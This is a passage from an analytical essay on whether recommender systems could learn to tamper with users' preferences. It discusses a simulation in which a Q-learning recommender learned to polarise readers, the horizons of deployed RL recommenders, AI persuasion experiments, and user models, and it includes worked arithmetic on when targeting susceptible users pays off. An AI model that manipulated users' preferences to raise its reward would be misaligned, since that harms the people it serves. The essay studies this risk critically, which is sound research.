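| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The readers change according to one rule. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing reader sees an article from the opposing side, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking on articles from her own side by a random "polarisation factor" $p$, which averages more than 1. This happens whether or not she clicks on the article. No probability can rise above 0.75, because Kasirzadeh and Evans thought it unrealistic for anyone to end up clicking on everything from one side. They based the rule on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, and they stress that their version is greatly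 simplified.

The recommender has no access to the click probabilities. Its record of a reader is six counts: how many articles it has shown her from each source and how many of those she has clicked on. Each click earns one point. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click on the last article counts about 97% as much as a click on the first.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by Q-learning, using a table with a separate value for every combination of counters and source. A large platform would use a neural network instead. They chose the table because tabular Q-learning provably converges towards the best policy, whereas a neural network might settle on a harmless policy even if a better, tampering one existed. Each training episode began with one of the five readers, picked at random. They then ran the finished policy for 10,000 episodes with each reader.

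With the two left-wing readers, the policy went through three phases. For about the first quarter of an episode, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the clicks revealed which way the reader leaned. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these readers click on only one in ten of them. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the readers clicked on more often than before.

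The policy did the reverse with the right-wing readers. For them, profiling and polarising must partly overlap. All six counters start at zero, so the policy begins the same way for every reader, and a left-wing article that tests a right-wing reader also polarises her.

The centrist reader serves as a control because the polarisation rule does not apply to her. The policy showed her what she already liked. Kasirzadeh and Evans do not report a run with fixed preferences, which their definition of exploitation calls for. But if preferences were fixed, recommending right-wing articles to a reader who had just shown that she preferred left-wing ones would only reduce clicks, so the second phase is hard to explain except as tampering.

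The same phases appeared with four readers who were not in the training, including one who initially clicked on half of all left-wing articles and 5% of the rest. These readers still followed the polarisation rule, so the result shows only that the policy carries over to people with different tastes, not that it would work on people who change in a different way.

A much cruder recommender got about as many clicks. It picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then always showed the source with the best click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that Q-learning converged on the polarising policy every time they retrained it, even though a safer policy would have earned a similar reward. But with enough training, tabular Q-learning should find the best policy even if its lead is small, so its convergence is weak evidence of what a system would learn from limited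 and noisy data.

The crude recommender was also somewhat harmful. About three of its ten random picks come from the side the reader opposes. If $p$ were always 1.1, these picks would raise the strong left reader's probability of clicking on left-wing articles from 0.4 to about 0.55 on average.

The gain from tampering depends heavily on $p$, which the paper specifies only as averaging more than 1. Suppose the system has already identified its user as the strong left reader. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks. If $p$ is always 1.1, seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18. If $p$ is 1.03, the best plan starts with four right-wing articles and gets 12.1. If $p$ is 1.02, no number of right-wing articles raises the total above 12.

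Three actions and six counters were enough for tampering because Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated readers who are easy to influence. Every opposing article pushes a partisan reader in the same direction, nothing pulls her back, and nobody else influences her. One of the counters also records how many such articles she has seen, which closely tracks how far she has shifted. The simulation shows that a simple policy can tamper with users like these, but Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that users are this easy to influence.

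### Could real training find such a policy?

With three sources and 30 steps, there are $3^{30}$, or about $2 \times 10^{14}$, possible sequences of articles. Q-learning assigns values to states, so it does not have to try every sequence, and the six counters can take just under two million combinations. But with twenty topics instead of three sources, the same kind of counters could take more than $10^{19}$ combinations over 30 steps. A real system therefore needs a neural network that generalises from the states in its data to similar ones, and it is no longer guaranteed to converge on the best policy.

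Noise also makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose a company wants to know whether a change raises the click rate from 5% to 5.1%, and each user sees one item. With the usual settings (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the company needs about 750,000 users in each group. Detecting a rise one tenth as large would take a hundred times as many.

Noise makes it especially hard for a system to learn early moves that lose clicks at first but gain more later. Suppose only 2% of users click on a dull item, compared with 5% for an ordinary one, but seeing it raises users' click rate on the next hundred items from 5% to 5.05%. Showing it loses 0.03 clicks per user at first and gains 0.05 later, for a net gain of 0.02. A test would need about 600 users in each group to detect the loss, but about 190,000 in each to establish the net gain. A system learning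 from the same data would have good evidence against the dull item long before it had any in its favour. If it stopped showing the item in the meantime, it would never collect the data needed to detect the net gain.

zdgroff's objection to Russell is based on this difficulty. In the discussion under the post, zdgroff added that changing someone probably takes prolonged exposure. A system would have to recommend the same kind of video many times, and the user's clicks on those videos should affect its reward far more than any later change in the user's behaviour.

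Another participant, reallyeli, guessed that training would select the same model even if extreme videos changed nobody, because people click on them straight away. If so, the policy gives up no clicks early on and is not tampering. To test which explanation is right, reallyeli suggested offering an algorithm a choice between an item people are likely to click on and a less attractive one that polarises those who do click. The simulated recommender faced nearly this choice when it showed right-wing articles to left-wing readers, except that its readers changed even if they did not click.

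The best reply to the noise objection is that large platforms have enough data to detect very small effects. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has more than 400 million daily users. In a week-long test on 5% of its traffic, *SWIM* (2026) measured a 0.351% increase in time spent in the app, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27% to 0.42%. It also detected a 0.048% increase in a seven-day retention measure, with a wide interval from 0.01% to 0.09%. *KuaiFormer* (2024) describes a change of about 0.1% in watch time on the same platform as statistically significant. By comparison, going from 5% to 5.1% is a relative increase of 2%.

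I find this reply convincing about measurement, but less so about learning. A test like this compares two complete systems and produces one number per metric. Training has to identify which of billions of recommendations was responsible for a later reward, a problem known as credit assignment. The 190,000 users in the example help only if the dull item affects all of them in much the same way, or if the system can predict whom it will affect. Users also have to see the item often enough, which is unlikely if its immediate results are poor.

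### How far ahead deployed systems look

Most recommenders avoid the credit assignment problem by not looking far ahead. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) still describes myopic training as typical for a common type of model that picks the initial candidates. But several large platforms have used RL with horizons from a few hours to weeks.

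**YouTube.** *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes an RL system that chooses among millions of videos. It is one of many sources of candidates, which a separate model then ranks. The RL system's reward adds up a user's activity over four to ten hours, which could cover one evening's viewing but is far too short to cover five evenings of sourdough videos.

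The training method makes a long campaign even harder to discover. The system learns from logs of what earlier recommenders showed, so it credits a video with what happened next under those recommenders. To keep the estimates stable, Chen and colleagues ignore how a new policy would change the user states that come up later. A first step that lowers immediate reward therefore gets full credit only if the old recommenders happened to take the later steps too. Training also skips videos that earned no reward, such as those the user did not click. Exploration stays close to what the model already rates highly, because purely random recommendations would probably give users a bad experience.

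In live tests, adding exploratory data raised watch time by 0.07%, and a correction for recommending several videos at once raised it by 0.85%. Both sides of each test used the same reward, so these gains do not measure the effect of the longer horizon.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain et al., 2019) did compare horizons, also on YouTube. For three weeks, a small share of users got a homepage ranked by estimated long-term engagement, while a control group got the production system's ranking by immediate engagement. The two models had the same structure and inputs. The long-term model counted engagement over a fixed, undisclosed number of days and gave less weight to later visits. Sessions in the long-term group had significantly more engagement.

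So a longer horizon can improve results on a real platform, but the test does not show why. Ie and colleagues mention probing a user's interests and improving her satisfaction as possible benefits, but a shift in her preferences could also raise the same metric. Their method assumes that items a user passes over have no effect on her, whereas in the news simulation unclicked articles caused much of the polarisation.

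*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes an RL system at Facebook that has only two actions, to send a push notification or to drop it. The system is rewarded for later activity on Facebook and receives a small penalty for each notification. It estimates the long-run value of each action and sends the notification if sending is better by a large enough margin. Facebook retrained it daily, in batches of tens of millions of steps. At first it did no better than the older system, which predicted clicks and interactions, but it did better as it learned from its own data. A related system for people who manage Facebook pages was trained on several weeks of data and improved daily, weekly and monthly activity.

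A notification system chooses when to interrupt people, so it has little control over what they believe. It could still learn to build a habit in them. Gauci and colleagues say that their system for notifying page managers could identify those who would stay active if notified. The published results would look much the same if notifications had made some managers more dependent on the app.

Planning may also have contributed little. One commenter on zdgroff's post took Facebook's choice of algorithm as a sign of at least short-term planning, but noted that the paper does not show whether a myopic bandit would have done as well. Gauci and colleagues built a tool that checks for this kind of problem before training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that RL adds nothing to an ordinary predictive score if nothing in a user's record helps to predict her next state.

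**Kuaishou.** Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, optimise directly for how soon people come back. If $T(s_i)$ is the time between the end of session $i$ and the start of the next, their system minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, T(s_i)$$

with $\gamma = 0.95$. A gap twenty sessions from now still counts about 36% as much as the next one. The system's action is a set of eight weights, one for each predicted response, such as watch time, likes or comments. The app scores the candidate videos with these weights and shows the top six. Such a policy could not single out sourdough for Dana, but it could learn that favouring videos likely to get comments tonight brings her back sooner tomorrow.

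Cai and colleagues' experience supports both sides of the argument about noise. People return to an app or stay away for many reasons unrelated to its recommendations. Heavy users come back quickly whatever they see, and the reward arrives hours or days after the recommendations. One standard RL method was too unstable to use in the live test. To make their own method work, the researchers adjusted each return time for a model's prediction, trained separate policies for more and less active users, and used immediate engagement as an extra training signal.

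Kuaishou then launched the system fully. Compared with a conventional search for good weights, it raised the frequency of app openings by 0.45% after 100 days. In a simulator built from user logs, a basic version of the method brought users back after an average of 2.001 days with $\gamma = 0$ and 1.961 days with $\gamma = 0.9$, so the longer horizon shortened simulated users' time away by about 2%.

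Kuaishou's more recent OneRec generates recommendations with a single large model and also uses RL. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate model of users' preferences that scores each generated video, and this score serves as the reward in training. Matveev and colleagues point out that this trains the recommender to agree with the reward model rather than to optimise long-term reward. The user does not respond during this step, so no change in her preferences can raise the score. Her later behaviour can affect training only once the company uses it to update the models.

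The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) warns that a recommender might learn to exploit errors in such a reward model, and describes a move towards feedback from real users. The new version increased time spent in Kuaishou's two apps by 0.467% and 0.741%. *ReAlign* (2026) lists similar systems for shopping search and advertising that use preference optimisation, a language-model training technique that teaches a model to favour better-rated outputs. "RL" in a description of a new recommender is therefore weak evidence that it plans ahead.

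A recommender that doesn't use RL may still have a long horizon. Pinterest's *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether users will return to saved items within one day or within seven. Using it raised clicks on revisited items by 0.95% to 1.42% in a two-month test with about 12 million users per group. A model like this can score one item at a time and still favour items for what users do a week later, because the label it predicts includes that later behaviour.

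A system might also plan without having learned a long-term policy. Matveev and colleagues trained a model of how music listeners respond, used it to simulate what would follow each possible recommendation, and chose the one with the highest predicted total reward. More simulation increased the predicted reward without further training of the recommender. They tested this only on a public dataset, and the planning looked no further than the end of a session. If the listener model also captured how tastes change, this kind of search could find an early recommendation that gives up immediate reward for more later, even if training had never rewarded such a move.

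Finally, the tests companies use to choose among recommenders act as an outer loop, which can capture longer-term effects than training does. Training with a ten-hour horizon would not reward an effect that takes weeks to build up, but the effect would count in a two-month test used to decide whether to keep the system. At Kuaishou, the gain in app openings grew steadily for 80 days and then rose sharply until day 100. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that training was working, but slowly forming habits could produce the same curve. The company could find out by giving both groups of users the same recommender afterwards and checking whether the gap remains.

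## Is choosing among existing items enough, or must the system create content?

The recommenders at YouTube and Kuaishou choose among videos made by others. The simulated recommender that learned to polarise its readers also chose among existing items, and it needed only three kinds of article. A system can therefore tamper with its users without creating content if they are as easy to influence as those simulated readers. Real people are probably harder to influence, so it matters how much a system can influence them with an existing catalogue, and how much more it could do so by creating new items.

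### What a system can do at each step

The recommender's simplest action is to show one item. The item's effect on Dana depends on what its maker put into it, and the recommender controls only whether she sees it.

An ordered list also gives the recommender some control over the alternatives. Dana might skip a sourdough clip beside a pasta clip, but try it if it appears beside five clips about car repairs. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that Kuaishou's OneRec produces a whole list at once instead of scoring each video separately, which helps it account for context.

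Over several weeks, a system can also use repetition and order. Its main advantage is that it can choose each item to build on the last, based on how Dana responded. A clip about shaping loaves may do nothing for her until she has seen a few about dough. A catalogue of 1,000 items allows about $10^{18}$ ordered lists of six, and $10^{90}$ ways to show one item a night for thirty nights, but most of these sequences would have nearly the same effect, so the numbers overstate the system's power.

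Notifications reach a user when she isn't using the app, so their timing matters as well as their content. An alert at ten in the evening, when she is usually bored, might bring her back whatever it recommends. *PushDualGen* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of choosing the videos in Kuaishou's notifications on about 150 million users for 14 days. The share of dislikes fell from 0.053% to 0.033%, but few additional people came back, with clicks up by only 0.43% and daily users by 0.05%. The test did not compare different times of day.

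A system that generates text, images or video can create an item to have a particular effect, instead of searching for an existing item that has it. If it generates conversation, it can also respond to what Dana has just said.

### How much does a larger catalogue help?

A catalogue limits a recommender's influence because the item that would persuade a particular user may not exist. Dana might take up baking if she saw someone make a good loaf in an oven as small as hers, without a mixer, in the hour after a child's bedtime. If nobody has filmed that, no recommender can show it to her.

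A larger catalogue is more likely to contain something close, but the returns diminish quickly. Suppose each item changes how long Dana will watch on future evenings, and these effects follow a normal distribution. The expected effect of the best of $n$ items then grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. The table gives more exact values, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Items in the catalogue | Best single item | Thirty best items, added together |
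|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 68 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 127 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.1 | 168 |

Showing a longer sequence of items increases viewing far more than choosing from a larger catalogue. If items change a user's nightly viewing by zero seconds on average, with a standard deviation of two seconds, the best of 1,000 items adds about six seconds and the best of a million adds about ten. Showing the thirty best of the 1,000 adds more than two minutes.

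Both comparisons depend on assumptions that could fail. One is that effects are normally distributed, which makes extreme effects very rare. If they instead followed a Pareto distribution with exponent 3, which allows for occasional huge effects, the best item in a catalogue a thousand times larger would be about ten times as strong. The last column also assumes that effects add up. If half of the accumulated effect wears off before each new item, no sequence, however long, can have more than twice the effect of its strongest item.

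### Creators make what ranks well

Catalogues also change in response to the recommender. If sourdough clips start to rank well, creators will film more of them.

This can matter much more than the number of uploads. If the best of 1,000 clips lies 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, adding 10,000 more at random raises the best to about 3.9. If creators instead make 1,000 variations on the current best clip every month, and these vary half as much as the original clips did, the best clip improves by about 1.6 standard deviations a month and reaches 19 after ten months. No real audience is that pliable, but the calculation shows why today's catalogue is a poor guide to what a recommender could eventually show.

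But creators would copy what ranks well, which may not be what changes people. If a clip gets Dana hooked on bread, she watches more of everybody's bread clips, and the clip's creator gets only a small part of the benefit, while the platform gets all of it. Creators therefore have less reason than the platform to make clips whose main effect comes later, unless the viewers they win over stay with their own channel.

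*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Jagadeesan, Immorlica and Lucier, 2024) models competition among creators as a game. Each creator can invest in quality and in tricks, such as clickbait, that raise engagement. In equilibrium, when no creator could do better by changing strategy, content with more tricks also tends to have higher quality. One plausible reason is that viewers tolerate clickbait only if something worth watching follows. Making the engagement metric harder to game can therefore lower quality. In some cases, a platform that maximises engagement leaves its users worse off than one that recommends at random. The model doesn't show how common such cases are, but it shows that a recommender can harm users through the content it encourages creators to make.

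A system with a long enough horizon could even support the creators whose content it needs. In the example by Boutilier and colleagues, the recommender kept a creator on the platform by sending her one extra user. The same tactic could keep sourdough creators on the platform until enough viewers were hooked. But the reward might take months to arrive, and the deployed RL systems described earlier look ahead only hours, days or weeks.

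### What tailored content adds

Creators need an audience, so none of them will film a clip for Dana alone. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) makes a similar point about advertising. A company that hires a celebrity cannot shoot hundreds of personalised advertisements, but a chatbot playing someone's romantic partner can adapt a message to that person. In the paper's example, a user asks the chatbot what to get for dinner, and it names a restaurant that has paid for the mention.

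The benefit of tailoring content depends on how closely it has to fit the user. Suppose 30 yes-or-no features determine whether a clip suits Dana, such as whether the baker has a small oven. There are about a billion combinations, so a catalogue of a million random clips has about one chance in a thousand of containing a perfect match. But the best clip in it will almost certainly match her on at least 27 of the 30 features. If each match adds equally to the effect, a tailored clip will then be at most about a tenth stronger than the best existing one. If a single mismatch ruins the effect, the tailored clip will still work, but the catalogue will almost never contain one that does.

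Cooking videos are probably closer to the first case, since Dana can enjoy a clip even if the oven in it is too big. Conversation is closer to the second. If she objects that she has no time to knead, a general introduction to bread won't address that, even if it suits her tastes.

Stronger actions also reduce how far ahead a system needs to look. In the original example, Dana needed five evenings of sourdough before she was hooked, and the campaign's total minutes overtook pasta's on the eighth. If one generated conversation could hook her on the first evening, sourdough would bring in 17 minutes over two evenings and pasta 12, so a two-day horizon would be enough.

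Short interactions are also easier to learn from. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives the example of a developer that pays people $20 an hour to chat with an AI system and then report their opinions. A budget of $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats. Barnes concedes that these reports would be a flawed signal, because they measure opinions straight after the chat and people do not always believe what they say they believe.

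A system that generates content still has to predict what would work on Dana. Suppose its estimates of how items will affect her have a correlation of only 0.3 with the true effects. If it picks the item it rates highest from a million, that item's true effect will be, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. A system with perfect estimates could do as well by choosing from ten items. The same limit applies to a generator that writes a million drafts and shows her the one it rates highest.

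### Most "generative recommenders" do not create content

The phrase "generative recommender" usually refers to a system that selects existing items by generating their IDs, not one that creates new items for each user. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), a tutorial, describes generative recommendation as training a model to generate the semantic ID of the next item. A semantic ID is a short series of codes that stands for an existing item, and similar items tend to share codes.

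The *OneRec Technical Report* describes the method at Kuaishou. The system gives each video three codes, from coarse to fine, based on its caption, speech, on-screen text and sampled frames, and on data about which videos appeal to the same users. A sourdough clip and a pasta clip might share the first code and differ in the second. The model generates the codes one at a time, much as a chatbot generates words, and the app looks up the corresponding video. Kuaishou uses codes because its catalogue contains billions of videos and keeps growing, which makes a separate output for every video impractical. In June 2025, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in the main parts of Kuaishou's two apps.

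YouTube uses a similar system, which He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) describe in *PLUM*. They adapted a language model to generate the codes of videos that a user is likely to click on. Fewer than 5% of the generated codes match no video. These codes are errors at YouTube, but a system that created content might treat them as requests for new videos.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao et al., 2024) introduced Meta's HSTU, which NVIDIA lists as a separate approach in a post for developers. HSTU represents a user's history as a series of items and actions, such as clicks and likes, and predicts what comes next. Versions with 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) improved metrics by 12.4% in live tests on a platform with billions of users. A recommender can evidently still gain a lot from better prediction without creating content.

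However, these systems are technically close to ones that write. He and colleagues report that their model can still produce ordinary text after learning the video codes. Kuaishou's notification model can write a line of text to go with the video it has chosen. Its designers treat that text as an optional explanation of the choice. In live use, the system uses the model's top 20 semantic IDs to refine its search among existing videos.

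### Feeds and advertisements made with AI

Some feeds consist entirely of generated content. Meta launched one, Vibes, in its Meta AI app in September 2025, and by February 2026 it was testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico. Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App* describes the new app as TikTok with only AI clips. Meta gave no exact usage figures (Kumari, 2026, *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*), but it did say that the amount of content people generated in the Meta AI app had tripled in a year. But Social Media Today points out that people had no simple way to make such videos there until Vibes arrived.

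In July 2026, Meta launched Pocket, an app that uses AI to build games from users' descriptions. It has a social feed of other people's games, which can respond to touch and use the player's camera and photos (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*). The same month, Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* presented an image generator that draws on Instagram for social context and a video generator that also produces sound.

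In both Vibes and Pocket, users decide what to generate and the feed shows the results to others. The recommender still chooses from a catalogue, but the catalogue can grow quickly and cheaply. Growth alone would add little if the items' effects are normally distributed. Remixing could add more. Vibes lets users make new versions of clips they find in the feed. This resembles the process in which creators vary whatever ranked best last month, but each variation takes much less work.

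The action space would expand further if the ranking system also chose what to generate for an individual viewer. Advertising is a likely place for this. Companies spent more than $700 billion on it in 2021, according to Burtell and Woodside, and they can easily test which of several versions gets the best response. RUSI's *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, a 2025 commentary from a British defence think tank, argues that AI systems can now analyse an audience, generate content for it and distribute it, which used to be separate jobs. It also cites experiments in which personalised messages from ChatGPT were more influential than general ones.

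Even so, a higher click rate for a generated advertisement would not prove that the advertisement changed people's preferences, since clearer wording might help them find a product they already wanted.

### How persuasive is generated text?

The evidence about conversation is stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, an AI system or a human argued for one of ten positions on British policy. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had, and they rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI system about something other than politics. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the researchers instructed them to persuade by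 providing information.

In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved participants about 14 points further than the control conversation did. Elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses, had an effect 6.0 points smaller than the AI systems did. The gap was still 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said at key moments. In the third experiment, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm had an effect 5.9 points smaller than the AI's, although a typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations.

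The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from volume. They wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how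 much of what they read was false.

These experiments don't compare generation with selection, because no group talked to a system that picked its replies from existing passages. If the number of claims is what matters, such a system might do fairly well. It would struggle mainly when a participant raised an objection that nobody had answered before.

Persuasion in a paid study also differs from preference change in a feed. Participants earned about £12 an hour and a typical political conversation lasted 14 minutes, while someone scrolling through videos can leave after two seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such sustained attention is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They also chose the goal and told the models to pursue it, whereas a recommender trained to increase engagement would first have to learn that changing users' preferences helps.

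The outcomes also differ, because a participant who changes her mind about a government policy may still want to watch the same videos. The donations are closer to a measure of preference, but they involved at most a pound and followed a single conversation about the charity.

Finally, most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A feed could offset some of this fading, because people return to it every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or make it grow.

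## How much must the system know about each user?

The simulated recommender that learned to polarise its readers kept only six counters for each reader. Some industrial recommenders now use a user's last 100,000 actions. The extra detail helps them predict clicks, but a system could predict Dana's next click almost perfectly without containing any information about how a week of sourdough recommendations would affect her. As the sourdough arithmetic showed, it may not need that information if enough users resemble her.

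### From counters to written profiles

The simplest user models are counters, such as the table of clicks by category and period that Kasirzadeh and Evans give as an example. With twenty categories and three periods, the table holds sixty numbers. It omits the order of clicks within each period and everything about an article except its category.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model learns for each user, and users who behave alike get similar lists. The list $p_u$ in matrix factorisation is one example. The individual numbers usually have no meaning that a person could name.

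A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, can work directly from a user's history and learn which past events matter for a given prediction. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ranks the feed for LinkedIn's 1.2 billion members. The model takes the last 1,000 posts in each member's training history, interleaved with her response to each. Because that history leaves out about nine in ten of the posts she didn't click on, 1,000 posts reach back a long way even for very active members. The model then adds each candidate post's popularity, counts of her past interactions with its author, and an embedding that a small language model makes from her LinkedIn profile. It predicts whether she will linger on, like, comment on or share the post.

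In live tests, this model raised time spent by 2.10% over the previous model while using about 80% fewer input features. But accuracy fell when the engineers removed the long-term counts of a member's interactions with each author. The profile embedding helped most with members who had taken fewer than ten actions.

Other platforms use longer histories. Meta's HSTU handles 8,000 items, according to *GEMs* (2026). *ECHO* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) extended the history to 100,000 events at Kuaishou, where an active user can generate 10,000 in a month. Comparing every event with every candidate video would take too long, so one component keeps 10,000 events per user and another selects up to 100 of those for each candidate. To score a bread video, such a system could retrieve the few baking clips that Dana watched last winter. The method raised time spent in Kuaishou's two apps by 0.240%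 and 0.373%.

Even a long history records only what a user did. Some models add a latent state, which is an estimate of something the system cannot observe, such as satisfaction, fatigue or habit. *Demonstrating Principled Uncertainty Modeling for Recommender Ecosystems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) simulates users with fixed interests and a satisfaction score that summarises how much they enjoyed past items, with recent ones counting more. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026) updates a simulated user's fatigue and satisfaction after each item. Researchers can define these states in a simulation, but a platform would have to infer them from behaviour. A user who closes the app may be tired or annoyed, or may have stopped for an unrelated reason.

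Language models can also write user profiles as text. *KVUse* (2026) gives an example prompt for merging a reader's old profile with her latest books into one paragraph of 150 to 300 words. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes the written profiles that Spotify has deployed for millions of users. The inputs include favourite artists, podcasts, hidden tracks, time of week and an optional note from the user. Spotify instructs the model to avoid sensitive inferences and uses filters to check for guesses about protected attributes and overreaching claims about emotions.

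Written profiles sometimes predict users' choices less well than behavioural data does. In a test of which tracks Spotify's users would play next, written profiles alone scored 0.937 on a scale where 1 is perfect, an embedding of users' behaviour scored 0.956, and the two together scored 0.962. *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues, 2026) compared written profiles with simple averages of item embeddings for 10,000 users of a streaming service. The averages worked better for habitual viewers, while the written profiles worked better for the 1,761 users who watched only things new to them during the test period.

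Chatbots can collect more personal material. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology describes systems that store old conversations, extract facts from them and build profiles of predicted preferences. A click log might show that Dana watches cooking videos at midnight, while a chatbot's memory might include her explanation that she can't sleep.

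### Predicting a click and predicting a change

LinkedIn's model estimates how likely a member is to act on a post, given her history. A system that tampers needs to estimate how her later behaviour would differ if it showed her one thing rather than another. For users with record $x$, this is

$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y(\text{push}) - Y(\text{no push}) \mid x\,\right]$$

where $Y(\text{push})$ is the number of clicks a user would make over some period if the system pushed a topic on her, and $Y(\text{no push})$ is the number if it did not. Nobody lives through both, so a log never contains both numbers for one person.

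A perfect click predictor can miss this difference. The user in the earlier A/B example became more likely to click on B each time she saw it. Other users might start with the same click probabilities but never change. At the first step, a click predictor correctly gives both kinds of user a score of 0.3 for B. But showing B ten times yields 1.9 more clicks than showing A ten times if the user changes, and 2.0 fewer if she doesn't.

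The system has identical records for Alice and Bob, the students who clicked on the same three articles for different reasons. A series on federal politics might turn Alice into a daily reader but have no effect on Bob, who clicked only to see his friends in the photos. Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that any practical redesign of the system's record would easily remove the influence of such hidden interests.

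Past data can also suggest an effect where none exists. Suppose half the students with three clicks are like Alice and will click on 60% of political articles next month whatever they see now. The other half are like Bob and will click on 10%. The app decides who sees the series partly by whether a student follows any politicians, but this isn't recorded in the training log. If 90% of the students like Alice and 10% of those like Bob see the series, students who saw it will click on 55% of political articles and the rest on 15%. The series appears to raise the click rate by 40 percentage points, although it had no effect on any student.

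If the app instead chose students at random, each group would contain about as many Alices as Bobs. Both groups would click on 35%, and the apparent effect would disappear. Adding the missing information to the log would not always be enough. If the app showed the series to every student who follows politicians and to nobody else, the log would contain no similar students to compare, some who saw the series and some who didn't. To estimate the effect, the app has to vary what it shows to people with the same record, for reasons unrelated to how they would have behaved anyway.

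Hertel and colleagues observe that LinkedIn members who spend more than 15 seconds on the first post in a session are more likely to do the same with later ones. The first post may have made them more interested, or they may simply have had more time to read. The pattern helps predict behavior in either case, but showing a different first post would change what they do next only in the first case.

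Even a randomised experiment measures only the average effect across users with the same record. If the series raises Alice's click rate by 20 percentage points and doesn't change Bob's, the experiment finds an effect of 10 points. To tell them apart, the system needs data on which they differ, such as how long each spends on the text or whether each still clicks when the photo shows a stranger.

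Services rarely make random recommendations because they are often bad. Corecco, Piatti and colleagues, in *SUBER*, warn that users may quickly abandon a service that shows them random or irrelevant items. They use a language model to simulate users instead, but a recommender trained this way learns how the language model responds, which may differ from how people would. Mladenov and colleagues say that systems optimising over many steps generally cannot learn from static data sets, because they need to know how users would have responded to other recommendations. The same difficulty affects models that predict preference change directly, such as the one Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained to estimate unwanted shifts.

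Slow effects are even harder to find in a log. Suppose an app shows each user sourdough with probability 0.1 on any evening, independently of other evenings. Only one user in 100,000 will see it five evenings in a row. That is about 4,000 of Kuaishou's 400 million daily users, but only ten users of an app with a million. A company could learn much more by deliberately assigning whole five-evening campaigns at random.

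### What is a user model worth to a tamperer?

Suppose a system can estimate, at least roughly, which users would change. We can calculate the value of that estimate from the two kinds of user in the A/B example. Over ten recommendations, pushing B gains 1.9 clicks from each susceptible user and loses 2.0 from every other user.

If a share $s$ of users is susceptible, pushing B on everybody gains $1.9s - 2.0(1-s)$ clicks per user on average. The average gain is positive only if $s$ is above $2.0/3.9$, or about 51%.

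Now suppose the system has a classifier that flags 80% of susceptible users and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Pushing B only on flagged users gains $0.8 \times 1.9s - 0.1 \times 2.0(1-s)$, which is positive if $s$ is above about 12%. With a perfect classifier, any $s$ above zero is enough. The table shows the average gain in clicks per user, including users the system leaves alone.

| Share of users who are susceptible | Push everyone | Push users flagged by the classifier | Push only susceptible users |
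|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.81 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| 20% | −1.22 | +0.14 | +0.38 |
| 60% | +0.34 | +0.83 | +1.14 |
| 90% | +1.51 | +1.35 | +1.71 |

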